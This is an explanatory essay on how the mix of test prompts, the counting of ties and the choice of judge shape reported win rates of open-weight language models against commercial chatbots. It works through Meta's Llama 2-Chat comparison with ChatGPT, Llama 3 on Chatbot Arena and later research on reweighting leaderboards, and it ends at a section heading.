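# How the choice of test prompts shapes win rates of open models against commercial chatbots

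## Win rates and the Llama 2-Chat comparison with ChatGPT

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. Researchers rely on it for requests whose answers no program can mark right or wrong, such as writing a cover letter or planning a weekend away. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run, often report a win rate against ChatGPT or a similar commercial chatbot as evidence of how far their models have caught up.

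*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that Meta's largest chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, had a win rate of 36% against ChatGPT, and described the two systems as "on par". A win rate below 50% can be consistent with parity because some comparisons end in ties. How much the win rate or the phrase "on par" tells us about the two systems depends on the prompts.

### From one comparison to a percentage

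An evaluator sends the same prompt to two models. The prompt may be a single message or a conversation ending with the user's latest message. A judge, either a person or another model, sees the two answers side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and picks one or declares a tie. The evaluator repeats this for every prompt in the set, then divides the first model's wins by the number of comparisons to get its win rate.

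The random order guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with those of real users of a discussion platform, shuffled the order for every item and did not tell its 100 annotators which answer came from a machine. Shuffling leaves the bias in each judgement but stops it from consistently favouring one side. *mimeo* (2026), which tested AI instructions compiled from experts' public work, used a stricter remedy by having every pair judged twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and averaging the two results.

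Even when the order is controlled, a win is one judge's judgment, and another competent judge may well disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation spent more than an hour on each comparison but agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the win rate an exact form. It has four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, a distribution of answers for each of the two models, and the probability that the judge prefers one answer to the other. With x for a prompt, y for the first model's answer and y′ for the second's,

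win rate = the average, over x, y and y′, of P(judge prefers y to y′, given x).

They also prove that any evaluation based only on preference data must take this form, possibly with the judge's probabilities passed through an increasing function, if it meets two conditions. It must follow the judge's preferences when there is a single prompt with a single pair of answers, and it must weight every prompt and answer by how often it occurs.

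The second condition matters most here. The evaluator chooses three of the four ingredients outright, including the distribution of prompts. Readers usually want to know how the models compare on the target use, meaning the real requests a model will receive. For a bank choosing a model to answer its customers, those are the customers' messages. For a company releasing a general assistant, they are whatever the public will ask, which nobody can list in advance. So evaluators write or collect a set of prompts and compute the win rate on that instead. The formula applies to either distribution, and the resulting percentage doesn't show how much the two differ.

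### What to do with ties

Zhang and Ranganath's judge always picks a winner, but real judges often declare ties. Researchers combine wins, ties and losses into one number in several ways.

The simplest way to handle ties is to count only wins, as in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on research tasks. Another convention gives each model half a point for a tie, so its score is its win rate plus half the tie rate, and 50% means an even result. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) excludes ties from the main analysis and computes wins as a share of the remaining comparisons. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an attempt to put a dollar value on AI output, a tie with a human expert counts as a full success. That makes sense for its purpose, since an employer loses nothing by getting work as good as the expert's.

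How ties are counted hardly matters when there are few of them. On the two benchmarks in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, 4 of 168 pairs of agents and 6 of 189 tied. Ties are more common in conversation. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of the votes they studied from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose between the answers, were draws. Lee, working with a different selection of Arena votes, found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models that were often compared and 21.1% among the pairs that were nearly even. At the low end of Lee's range of pairs, the stronger model's lead over an even split was 13.3 percentage points when ties were dropped and 10.5 when each tie counted as half a win for each model.

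Tang and colleagues found little evidence that a tie means the two models are equally good. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and for subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on the questions rated least difficult and 35% more likely on those rated least subjective. The gap between the two models' ratings was almost unrelated to how often they tied, except that ties were slightly rarer where the gap was widest. Rating systems also predicted the outcomes of votes slightly better, by 1–3% in relative terms, when they did not adjust ratings after a tie. These are associations, and the difficulty ratings are one model's judgment, but they suggest that the tie rate depends partly on the prompt set. An evaluator who adds easy factual questions should therefore expect more ties, whichever models are being compared.

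### Meta's evaluation of July 2023

Llama 2-Chat is the dialogue version of Llama 2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it first on example conversations and then on annotators' preferences between pairs of answers. Touvron and colleagues had human judges compare it with three open-weight families (Falcon, MPT and Vicuna), Google's PaLM chat model, and ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT model in Meta's comparison was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, one of the versions that OpenAI announced for developers in March 2023. It was already out of date when Meta published. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* had set 27 June 2023 as the date when applications requesting gpt-3.5-turbo without specifying a version would move to a newer one. OpenAI also had a better model available, GPT-4, and on academic benchmarks Touvron and colleagues saw a large gap between it and Llama 2 70B.

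The models in this comparison are now outdated, so it is not a good basis for choosing a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 went out of service on 13 September 2024, and the last gpt-3.5-turbo version had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. The comparison is still worth studying because its design is unusually well documented. Meta published the number of prompts for each opponent, the standing instructions it gave each model, the question it put to its judges, the tie rate and a list of reservations. Meta has since changed its approach, collecting about 7,000 prompts, including some on reasoning and coding, for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

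The prompt set for the ChatGPT comparison had 4,173 entries. Of these, 1,917 were single-turn prompts, one user message with no earlier conversation, and 2,256 were multi-turn prompts, in which the message comes with the conversation that led to it. Meta's staff gathered the single-turn prompts by hand, and annotators produced the conversations by chatting with one or both of the competing models. Both kinds fell into the same five categories:

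- factual questions
- writing and content creation
- language assistance
- recommendations
- dialogue

A conversation could belong to two categories because its topic could change. The published examples include a question about how Anne Frank's diary was discovered, a request for a short story about an evil dragon who sees the error of its ways, and a message from someone who keeps losing their keys.

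Before the user's message, both models received the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. Meta also ran the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, and Llama 2-Chat did better. Each model could take in 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context and write up to 2,000 more.

Three annotators rated each pair of answers, which were labeled Model A and Model B in random order. Meta had tried five annotators in earlier experiments and saw no significant change in the results. Annotators judged which response was better, "helpful while also being safe and honest". Their seven-point scale had "About the same" in the middle and three steps in favor of each model: "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

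Meta presents the outcome as a result about helpfulness, but the annotators gave one overall verdict on helpfulness, honesty and safety. The question included no rule for weighing these qualities against each other, so if one answer was fuller and the other more cautious, each annotator had to decide which mattered more. A win could mean that an answer was more useful, or that it was about as useful and seemed safer. For most requests in the five categories, such as a request for a dragon story, the three qualities probably favor the same answer, but on a medical or legal question they can favor different ones.

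Touvron and colleagues report wins, ties and losses from these ratings, but they give no rule for combining three seven-point ratings into one outcome. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose two annotators rate a pair "About the same" and the third rates A much better. By majority vote, the pair is a tie. Averaging the three ratings puts A slightly ahead, which could be a win or a tie depending on where the evaluator draws the line. The number of ties therefore depends partly on a decision that readers cannot check.

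### Thirty-six per cent and "on par"

Llama 2-Chat 70B won 36% of its comparisons against ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 51.75%, slightly above even. The other conventions for counting ties give quite different win rates.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Llama 2-Chat 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | wins | 36% | 32.5% |
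| Halve ties | wins + ½ ties | 51.75% | 48.25% |
| Drop ties | wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Count ties as successes | wins + ties | 67.5% | 64% |

Both models look weak if only wins count, and strong if ties count as successes too. Llama 2-Chat leads by a few points in every row, and that lead is the only evidence Touvron and colleagues have for calling it "competitive" and "on par" with ChatGPT. The 36% win rate and the phrase "on par" therefore describe the same data. A reader who sees only the 36% and assumes that ChatGPT won the other 64% would badly misread the comparison, because the 64% includes ties.

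Llama 2-Chat's lead is small but not trivial when counted in prompts. If the percentages apply to all 4,173 prompts, it won about 1,500 comparisons and lost about 1,355, a difference of about 145. Touvron and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of between 1% and 2% for the evaluation.

The score with ties halved also hides how often the models tied. Because wins, ties and losses add up to 100%, it always equals 50% plus half the difference between wins and losses, here 50 + 3.5/2, or 51.75%. A model that won 3.5% of comparisons, tied the rest and never lost would get the same score. Someone switching from ChatGPT to that model would hardly notice the change, while someone switching to Llama 2-Chat 70B would, according to these judges, get a worse answer about one time in three and a better one slightly more often. Touvron and colleagues suggest in their abstract that their models "may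 be a suitable substitute" for closed ones, and for that purpose the 32.5% loss rate is at least as informative as the 51.75% score.

The prompts could distinguish between models when the gap was wide enough on the kinds of task they contained. In other comparisons by Meta, on largely the same prompts, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had a win rate of more than 75% against Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size, so bland prompts alone can't explain the near-even result with ChatGPT.

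### Results by category

The two models were nearly even overall, but the results varied by kind of task. ChatGPT did better on language assistance, and Llama 2-Chat 70B did better on factual questions. Touvron and colleagues warn against treating the factual-question result as a finding about knowledge. They found cases in which both models answered correctly and the annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's response for its style. They add that these results do not indicate how often either model makes things up.

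One published pair of answers, to a request for a haircut that looks great on everybody, shows how this can happen, although it concerns advice rather than fact. Llama 2-Chat 70B replied as a hairdresser, said that no cut suits everyone, and recommended a bob or a pixie cut depending on face shape. ChatGPT first said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then suggested a bob, a layered cut or a pixie cut. The advice is nearly identical, so judges will choose on manner or, if they don't care about manner, call it a tie.

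"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" does not report how many factual questions were decided by style, so we can't tell how much style affected the category result. But a win in that category may reflect style rather than accuracy. Judges could mark two correct answers "About the same", and Tang and colleagues found that draws are more common on objective questions, which suggests that judges often do so. When Meta's annotators chose by style instead, they added wins to a category whose name suggests accuracy. Users do care about style, and preferring an answer for its style is legitimate, but that preference isn't evidence that one model is more knowledgeable.

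### The same contest with GPT-4 as judge

Llama 2-Chat looks much stronger in a second comparison with ChatGPT by Touvron and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 to choose between the two models' answers, with the order randomly swapped, and reported a win rate of more than 60% for the latest Llama 2-Chat. They used a validation set of 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts.

A good part of the gap between the 36% human win rate and the figure above 60% probably comes from how ties are counted. The summary chart of GPT-4's verdicts excludes ties and divides wins by wins plus losses. If the figure above 60% was calculated the same way, the comparable human win rate is 52.6%. The treatment of ties would then account for about 17 of the 24 points between 36% and 60%, leaving a gap of at least seven points.

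Between the evaluations, the judge changed from three human annotators to GPT-4, and the prompt set changed from about 4,000 prompts to 584 different ones. Either change could have produced the remaining difference. To tell their effects apart, Meta would have needed GPT-4's verdicts on the 4,000 prompts or human verdicts on the 584, and it had neither.

The paper has one cleaner comparison, in which the judge changed but the prompts stayed the same. Meta judged answers to the validation prompts with both GPT-4 and its own reward model, a model trained on annotators' preferences to score answers. Meta had used this reward model to train Llama 2-Chat, so it expected the scores to favour its own system. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, and the change of judge is the natural explanation.

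*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that the judge explains everything in the human comparison. Human and model judges assessed nine models on the same prompts, and the two sets of win rates followed each other closely. But those win rates are averages over many opponents, so the judges could still differ by several points on a single pairing, and the gap to be explained here is no larger than that. The prompts are also suspect because Meta had tracked successive versions of Llama 2-Chat on the validation set, and its decisions along the way may have suited those prompts in particular.

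### The authors' reservations

Touvron and colleagues list four limitations of the human evaluation. Their prompt set is large by academic standards but covers far fewer kinds of request than real-world use. It contains no coding or reasoning prompts. Annotators judged only the final answer in each conversation, not the experience of working through a task over several turns. Because such judgements are subjective and noisy, different prompts or different instructions to the annotators could have changed the results.

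## The mix of prompts as a set of weights

A model's overall win rate is the average of its win rates on each kind of task, weighted by the mix of prompts, meaning the share of the prompt set that falls into each kind. A model rarely wins equally often on every kind of task, so changing the mix can change its overall win rate. This effect is easy to calculate when two prompt sets differ only in their mix.

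### The win rate as a weighted average

Suppose an evaluator sorts N prompts into kinds, such as writing, factual questions and travel advice, with each prompt in exactly one kind. Let n_k be the number of prompts of kind k, and v_k the number of those that the model wins. The overall win rate is the total number of wins divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by n_k gives

win rate = Σ v_k / N = Σ (n_k / N) × (v_k / n_k) = Σ s_k × w_k,

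where s_k is the share of the prompt set that belongs to kind k, and w_k is the win rate on that kind. The formula needs no statistical assumptions, since both sides count the same wins.

Now suppose the evaluator swaps some prompts of kind b for prompts of kind a, so that a share d of the set moves from b to a, and the win rate on each kind stays the same. The sum gains d × w_a and loses d × w_b, so

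change in win rate = d × (w_a − w_b).

Replacing some prompts of one kind with prompts of another doesn't change the overall win rate if the model wins equally often on both kinds. Otherwise, the change grows with the share of prompts replaced and with the gap between the two win rates.

In an invented example with no ties, a model wins 60% of its comparisons on open-ended writing and 40% on closed problems, which have a single right answer.

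| Prompt mix (writing / closed problems) | Calculation | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 | 54% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 | 50% |
| 30 / 70 | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 | 46% |

The model beats its competitor on the first mix and loses on the last, though neither model has changed. Between the first mix and the last, 40% of the prompts are switched from the kind where the model wins 60% of the time to the kind where it wins 40%. That 20-point difference, applied to 40% of the prompts, lowers the overall win rate by eight points. Because the overall win rate is a weighted average of these two rates, no mix of the two kinds can move it above 60% or below 40%.

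The same arithmetic gives the error in using a published win rate to estimate the win rate in the target use. If r_k is the share of kind k in the target use, the error is Σ (s_k − r_k) × w_k. This is coverage error, which arises because a prompt set omits parts of the target use or gives them the wrong weight. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would not reduce it.

The formula also works for the tie rate and for the score that counts a tie as half a win. It needs an adjustment when an evaluator drops ties, because each kind of prompt then counts in proportion to its number of decided comparisons. If half of the writing comparisons end in ties and none of the comparisons on closed problems do, an even mix of the two gives writing only a third of the weight.

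A modest change in the mix of prompts could have reversed the result of Meta's comparison with ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 51.75%, counting each tie as half a win, and its results varied by category. If, for example, it scored 20 points higher in one category than in another, moving just under 9% of all prompts from the stronger category to the weaker one would have erased its lead.

Gaps between kinds of prompt can be much wider than that. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama 2-Chat 70B on 30 sampled prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on game programming in Python, 73.3% on database queries, 66.7% on poetry and 53.3% on film recommendations. The samples are small and the judge came from the same developer as GPT-4, so the exact figures are unreliable, but chance is very unlikely to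 produce a gap of 43 points. Moving a tenth of a prompt set from film recommendations to game programming would raise GPT-4's overall win rate by more than four points.

On the Arena, though, game programming accounted for only 0.2% of prompts. Replacing all of it with film recommendations would have lowered GPT-4's win rate there by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a large advantage in a rare kind of task has little effect on a model's overall win rate.

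### Llama 3-70B against five commercial models

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and users of Chatbot Arena were soon ranking its 70-billion-parameter version alongside the best commercial models. The next month LMSYS, the group that ran the site, examined why in *What's up with Llama 3?*, which covers 8,266 battles, as the site calls its comparisons, between Llama 3-70B and five leading commercial models. These models have long been superseded, but the analysis is still a clear example of a nearly even overall win rate made up of uneven rates on different kinds of prompts. Visitors to the site wrote the prompts, whereas Meta's own human evaluation of Llama 3 used a set divided by capability.

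| Opponent | Battles | Battles without ties | Llama 3-70B's win rate, ties dropped | The same, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,959 | 1,328 | 51.28% | 51.58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,413 | 1,620 | 50.06% | 49.48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 preview) | 1,271 | 881 | 48.58% | 49.04% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 526 | 349 | 50.72% | 52.12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 2,097 | 1,437 | 47.74% | 47.73% |

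About 32% of the battles were ties. Pooling the rest gives Llama 3-70B a win rate of 49.6%, almost exactly even.

The results by topic were less even. LMSYS had Llama 3-70B itself sort the prompts into topics. The model's win rate was high on brainstorming and writing, and lowest on closed technical tasks such as mathematics and translation. It was highest on data processing, but that category had only 19 examples, and LMSYS rightly treated the result as inconclusive.

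LMSYS also measured how demanding each prompt was. GPT-4-Turbo checked it against seven criteria and gave it one point for each that it met:

- specificity (the prompt asks for a specific output)
- domain knowledge
- complexity (several levels of reasoning, components or variables)
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Llama 3-70B's win rate in 1,000 battles against the three top models on the leaderboard fell from 50% or higher on the prompts that met the fewest criteria to the low 40s on those that met the most. In a separate sample of about 3,500 battles, LMSYS classed roughly 27% as hard. If Llama 3-70B's win rate was, say, 15 points lower on hard prompts than on the rest, doubling their share to 54% would have lowered its overall win rate by about four points, for example from 50% to 46%.

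The number of criteria a prompt meets is a crude measure, because creativity and technical accuracy each add one point, and Llama 3-70B was good at creative tasks. To separate the effects of the criteria, LMSYS fitted a decision tree, which splits the prompts in two by the criterion that best separates wins from losses, then splits each group again in the same way. The first split was on specificity. Llama 3-70B won around 60% of battles on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. It did worse on closed reasoning questions without a practical setting, many of them logic puzzles and mathematical word problems.

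The 60% is probably a little too high. A decision tree is built from the splits that make the groups differ most, so it tends to include some chance differences along with the real ones, and new battles would usually show a smaller gap. But the split on specificity agrees with the topic results, which came from a different way of sorting the prompts.

### Repeated prompts

Every repeat of a prompt adds to its weight. LMSYS found that about 9% of the prompts in these battles were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and removing them barely changed Llama 3-70B's results. The largest shift was 1.4 points, against the opponent with the fewest battles. The pooled win rate stayed at 49.6%.

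Removing these battles made no difference to the weighted average because Llama 3-70B had won about 49% of the decided battles that LMSYS removed, almost the same as its win rate on the others. LMSYS also checked whether a few very active voters had skewed the result. Giving every voter equal weight changed Llama 3-70B's score (counting each tie as half a win), this time against all opponents, from 54.1% to 54.3%.

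Repeats do affect the ranking when a model does unusually badly on the repeated prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, had done poorly. Once they had added 250 copies, a third of the enlarged set, the model had fallen well down the ranking.

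Liu and colleagues propose a rating that does not change when exact copies of a prompt are added. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts that separate the models and two others choose models to compete on them. A model's rating depends on how it performs once no player would gain by changing strategy. Copies of a prompt share the weight the original would have had alone. In the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 copies added.

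Ignoring repetition helps protect a rating against junk and manipulation, but it also discards information about how often people ask for something. A win rate for a target use has to reflect that frequency. If a tenth of a company's customers ask how to reset a password, the company wants that question to count for a tenth of the result.

### Rankings on 53 models

A newer and larger set of votes shows how much the choice of category can matter. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes on 53 models, which LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, collected between April and July 2025. They had a language model describe the topic of each prompt, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and arranged the clusters into 53 middle-level and eight top-level categories, correcting some groupings by hand.

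About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. Jung and colleagues attribute this to an overrepresentation of software developers and people who work on AI. Anyone can use the site, so no evaluator chose that share, but it still determines how much programming prompts count toward the win rates.

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each middle-level category and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. At the low end, it was 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for web frontend (the visible parts of websites), and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Some of the disagreement is noise because each category has far fewer votes than the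 whole dataset, although Jung and colleagues used a statistical adjustment to limit the influence of small samples.

Some models ranked much higher in one category than they did overall. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its win rate in other categories. That gap is too large to be luck, even though luck alone would produce a few striking results among so many models and categories.

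MiniMax-M1 ranked first in mathematics by voter preference but fourth by accuracy. When only one of two answers to a mathematical question was correct, voters chose the correct one just 74% of the time. Changing the weights corrects the mix of questions but doesn't change how voters judge the answers.

Jung and colleagues also worry about prompts with little value as tests. More than 1,000 were only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". These prompts have little weight, however. The strawberry question makes up 0.15% of the data, so it can shift a typical win rate by at most about 0.15 points, which could matter only when models are almost level.

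Larger changes to the mix of prompts can reorder a leaderboard even if no existing vote changes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 earlier Arena votes on 55 models and, for each model, added copies of existing battles in the language where it ranked highest. With at most 10,000 added battles, some models rose by as many as 15 places. Extra battles in Croatian moved the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, the largest rise was 14 places.

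Changes in leaderboard rank exaggerate the underlying changes in score because many models have nearly equal scores. A gain of two or three points in win rate may move a model up 15 places.

### Choosing other weights

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of prompts of one kind can't dominate the result. This would make a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but its results would depend on how the evaluator grouped the prompts. Three of the eight top-level categories used by Jung and colleagues are software development, data and AI, and infrastructure. If those three make up the 30% of prompts on software, equal weights would raise their share to 37.5%. Merging them into one category would instead lower their share to about 17%.

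Jung and colleagues' interactive tool lets readers set the weights themselves. Readers select the relevant categories from a tree, exclude subcategories and give some categories more weight than others. The tool then recalculates the ranking. In the formula, it keeps each w_k and replaces each s_k with the reader's weight. Readers can also open the prompts behind any figure to check that a category contains what its name suggests.

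Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, each choosing among ten models for a particular purpose, such as a tutoring chatbot. One participant who had thought Claude Opus was the best model found Gemini Pro ahead in the categories that mattered to them. Another found that some broad categories that looked relevant contained irrelevant subcategories. A third disregarded a result in which Kimi had won every comparison in a mathematics education category, because the sample was so small.

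That participant was right to be careful, because a reader who puts half the weight on a category with a few dozen votes gets a total that is almost as unreliable as those votes. The researchers also did not follow people after they chose a model, so the study shows how they used the tool but not whether they ended up with better models. Jung and colleagues caution that readers may set weights that reflect narrow aims or a poor understanding of their own needs. A company that wanted to justify a model it had already picked could probably find weights that favored it.

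### Predicting the result for a single prompt

Categories are a compromise between grouping similar prompts and having enough votes in each group. Two prompts about Python may differ more than a Python prompt and a logic puzzle, but if an evaluator keeps narrowing the categories, each will soon have only one vote, which is too few to estimate a useful win rate. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, avoid this problem by training a language model to predict the outcome of the contest on each prompt.

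Their method extends the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings. The standard version gives every model one number, its coefficient, and makes the chance that model i beats model j depend only on the difference between their numbers:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i)).

Equal coefficients give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 gives the stronger model about 60%. Each model has the same θ for every prompt. Frick and colleagues make θ depend on the prompt. Their language model reads the prompt and produces a coefficient for every model on the leaderboard, and the formula turns these into a predicted vote for any pair. They train the language model on votes people have cast, so it learns which features of a prompt go with wins for which models. It can then predict votes on a prompt that nobody has voted on by drawing on votes for similar ones.

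In the invented example, the first model's lead would be about 0.4 for a typical writing prompt and −0.4 for a typical closed problem. A bank could run each of its saved customer messages through the trained model and average the predicted win rates. This would estimate the win rate for the bank's own use without sorting messages into categories or collecting new votes.

On Chatbot Arena data, Frick and colleagues found that these predictions captured differences between models better than a single averaged leaderboard did. The predictions also improved with scale along a power law, as language models themselves do. Frick and colleagues then built a router, which uses the predictions to choose a model for each prompt, and it took first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in January 2025. *Introducing Max*, from Arena, the company that now runs the site, describes a later router that draws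 on more than five million votes and also reached first place overall, with a score of 1500.

First place for a router is encouraging but not decisive, because a router that ignored the prompt and always chose the strongest model would tie with that model for first. The benefit of using the prompt is the router's lead over the best single model, and rank alone doesn't show the size of that lead. The router was also ranked by the same public whose votes had trained it, so its predictions may be worse in a hospital or a law firm, where the prompts and judges are different.

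The predictions also need error bars, because a coefficient alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, supply them for a simpler version of the idea. They modeled the strength of ten models from the 2025 LMArena data as depending on ten prompt tags, such as code, creative writing and mathematics. They then calculated which ranks were consistent with the votes.

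Some differences were clear. Grok-4 ranked last of the ten on prompts with the tags of complex coding work and first on creative prompts, and the 95% interval for each rank included no other rank. Qwen-Max went from second to ninth. But many apparent differences could have been chance. ChatGPT-4o ranked third on problem-solving prompts, but the votes were consistent with any rank from first to eighth.

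Grok-4's last place in the coding mix depends on the assumption that the effects of different tags can be added together. Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimate an effect for each tag and sum them, so they treat a prompt about complex code as complexity plus code and nothing more. Taken one at a time, none of the six tags in the mix put Grok-4 lower than ninth, and it ranked first for domain knowledge. It comes last only when the effects are summed, and the error bars don't account for the possibility that summing them is wrong.

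### When the overall average is enough

A single number is still useful for some decisions. A developer choosing the default model for a public chatbot can't give every user a table of 53 categories, so an average over what people ask is a sensible basis for the choice. If a reader's use resembles the prompt mix, the published win rate is the number they need, and a breakdown by category would only add noise.

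A test's mix of prompts doesn't have to match a user's closely. The error depends on the difference in each kind of prompt's share multiplied by the model's win rate on that kind, so too many prompts of one kind and too few of another do no harm if the model does equally well on both. Someone who wants help with home maintenance can rely on LMArena's overall ranking, despite all its software prompts, because the ranking for home maintenance is nearly the same. If one model wins more than half of the decided comparisons on every kind of prompt, it comes out ahead under any mix.

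The average win rate is least useful when it is close to 50% but the rates for different kinds of prompts differ widely. In the invented example, suppose that half of the users only write and the other half only solve closed problems. The overall win rate is 50%, but the first model is better for the writers and the second is better for the problem-solvers. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the choice of model makes no difference to either group.

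All of these remedies need some votes on the kinds of prompt the reader cares about. If a kind is missing from the prompt set, it has zero weight and an unknown win rate, which reweighting cannot recover. Meta's comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, for example, included no coding or reasoning prompts, so readers could not use it to estimate win rates on those tasks.

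## Leaving out coding and reasoning

The lack of coding and reasoning prompts in Meta's evaluation matters more to readers who often need help with such tasks, and more if Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT differ widely on them.

### Excluded tasks and rare tasks

Reweighting can correct for a category that is rare in the test prompts, but not for one that is missing. Suppose coding had made up 0.5% of Meta's 4,173 prompts, or about 21, and that it makes up 20% of a reader's target use. The reader could correct the mix by multiplying the weight of each coding prompt by 40 and cutting the weight of every other prompt by about a fifth. A win rate measured on 21 prompts is typically off by about 11 points through chance alone, which at a weight of 20% would move the overall figure by about two points. The corrected figure would still be usable, and a few hundred more coding prompts would make it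 more precise.

A reader who applies the published score to such a use anyway is making an assumption about the missing tasks. Let W be the measured score, s the share of the target use that the evaluator excluded, and w_x the score the model would have had on the excluded part. Then

true score = (1 − s) × W + s × w_x,

which equals W only if w_x = W. Anyone who takes 51.75% as Llama 2-Chat's score for all purposes is assuming that it would also score 51.75% on code. That isn't absurd, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But GPT-4's lead over the same Llama 2-Chat model was far larger on game programming than on film recommendations, so a score on advice and stories is a poor guide to a score on code.

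### The jelly-bean prompt

Touvron and colleagues say they included no coding or reasoning prompts, but their table of examples has one labeled "Reasoning (math/problem-solving)". In it, a user asks how many jelly beans are left in a jar of 60 after 35% are gone, the assistant answers 39, and the user then asks to see the reasoning.

The example shows that Meta had at least one such prompt in its collection at some stage, but not that Meta used it in the comparison with ChatGPT. Other labels in the table, such as "Identity / Personas", don't match the five categories that Meta describes, so the examples may come from a larger collection from which Meta later removed the reasoning prompts. Or Meta may have meant only that nobody set out to test reasoning, though some of the annotators' conversations ended up including arithmetic. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation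 is right.

Under either reading, the comparison was not a test of reasoning. The jelly-bean prompt is a weak test because the conversation already contains the right answer and the calculation behind it, and the model only has to spell them out. Touvron and colleagues also do not report a separate result for reasoning, so even if the comparison included a few dozen such prompts, readers have no win rate for them to reweight.

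### Why evaluators leave out code

Touvron and colleagues give no reason for the omission where they list it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explain that they removed coding prompts and prompts in languages other than English from a human evaluation because crowd workers could not review them reliably. The developers of Koala, an earlier open chatbot, removed coding prompts for the same reason.

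Crowdworkers may be unable to judge code, which is a serious reason to leave out coding prompts. To tell whether forty lines of Python work, a rater has to be able to program or take the time to run them. Gudibande and colleagues hired raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at about $15 an hour. They chose them for their approval ratings, experience on the site and location in an English-speaking country, none of which shows that a rater can program.

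Including code with raters who couldn't follow it would have replaced the error from leaving code out with error from unreliable ratings. Suppose Llama 2-Chat's true score were 30% on coding and 51.75% on everything else, and coding made up 20% of the target use. Its true overall score would be 47.4%. If the raters picked at random on coding, they would give it 50% there, and its measured overall score would be 51.4%, compared with 51.75% when coding is left out. Including code would therefore have removed less than a tenth of the error, and readers would have believed that the comparison covered code. Raters who choose the more confident answer could do worse than random.

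Code is better tested separately from the crowd comparison. A program can run the model's code against a set of tests, which needs no human judge, and the tone of the answer doesn't affect the result. Such tests can't mark answers to some questions about code, such as why an error message keeps appearing or how to organise a project, so an evaluator has to pay programmers to judge those. Both kinds of result can be reported alongside the crowd's win rate as a separate figure. Leaving code out of a crowd comparison is defensible, provided that nobody presents the remaining score as a measure of the whole model.

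### Small models that imitated ChatGPT

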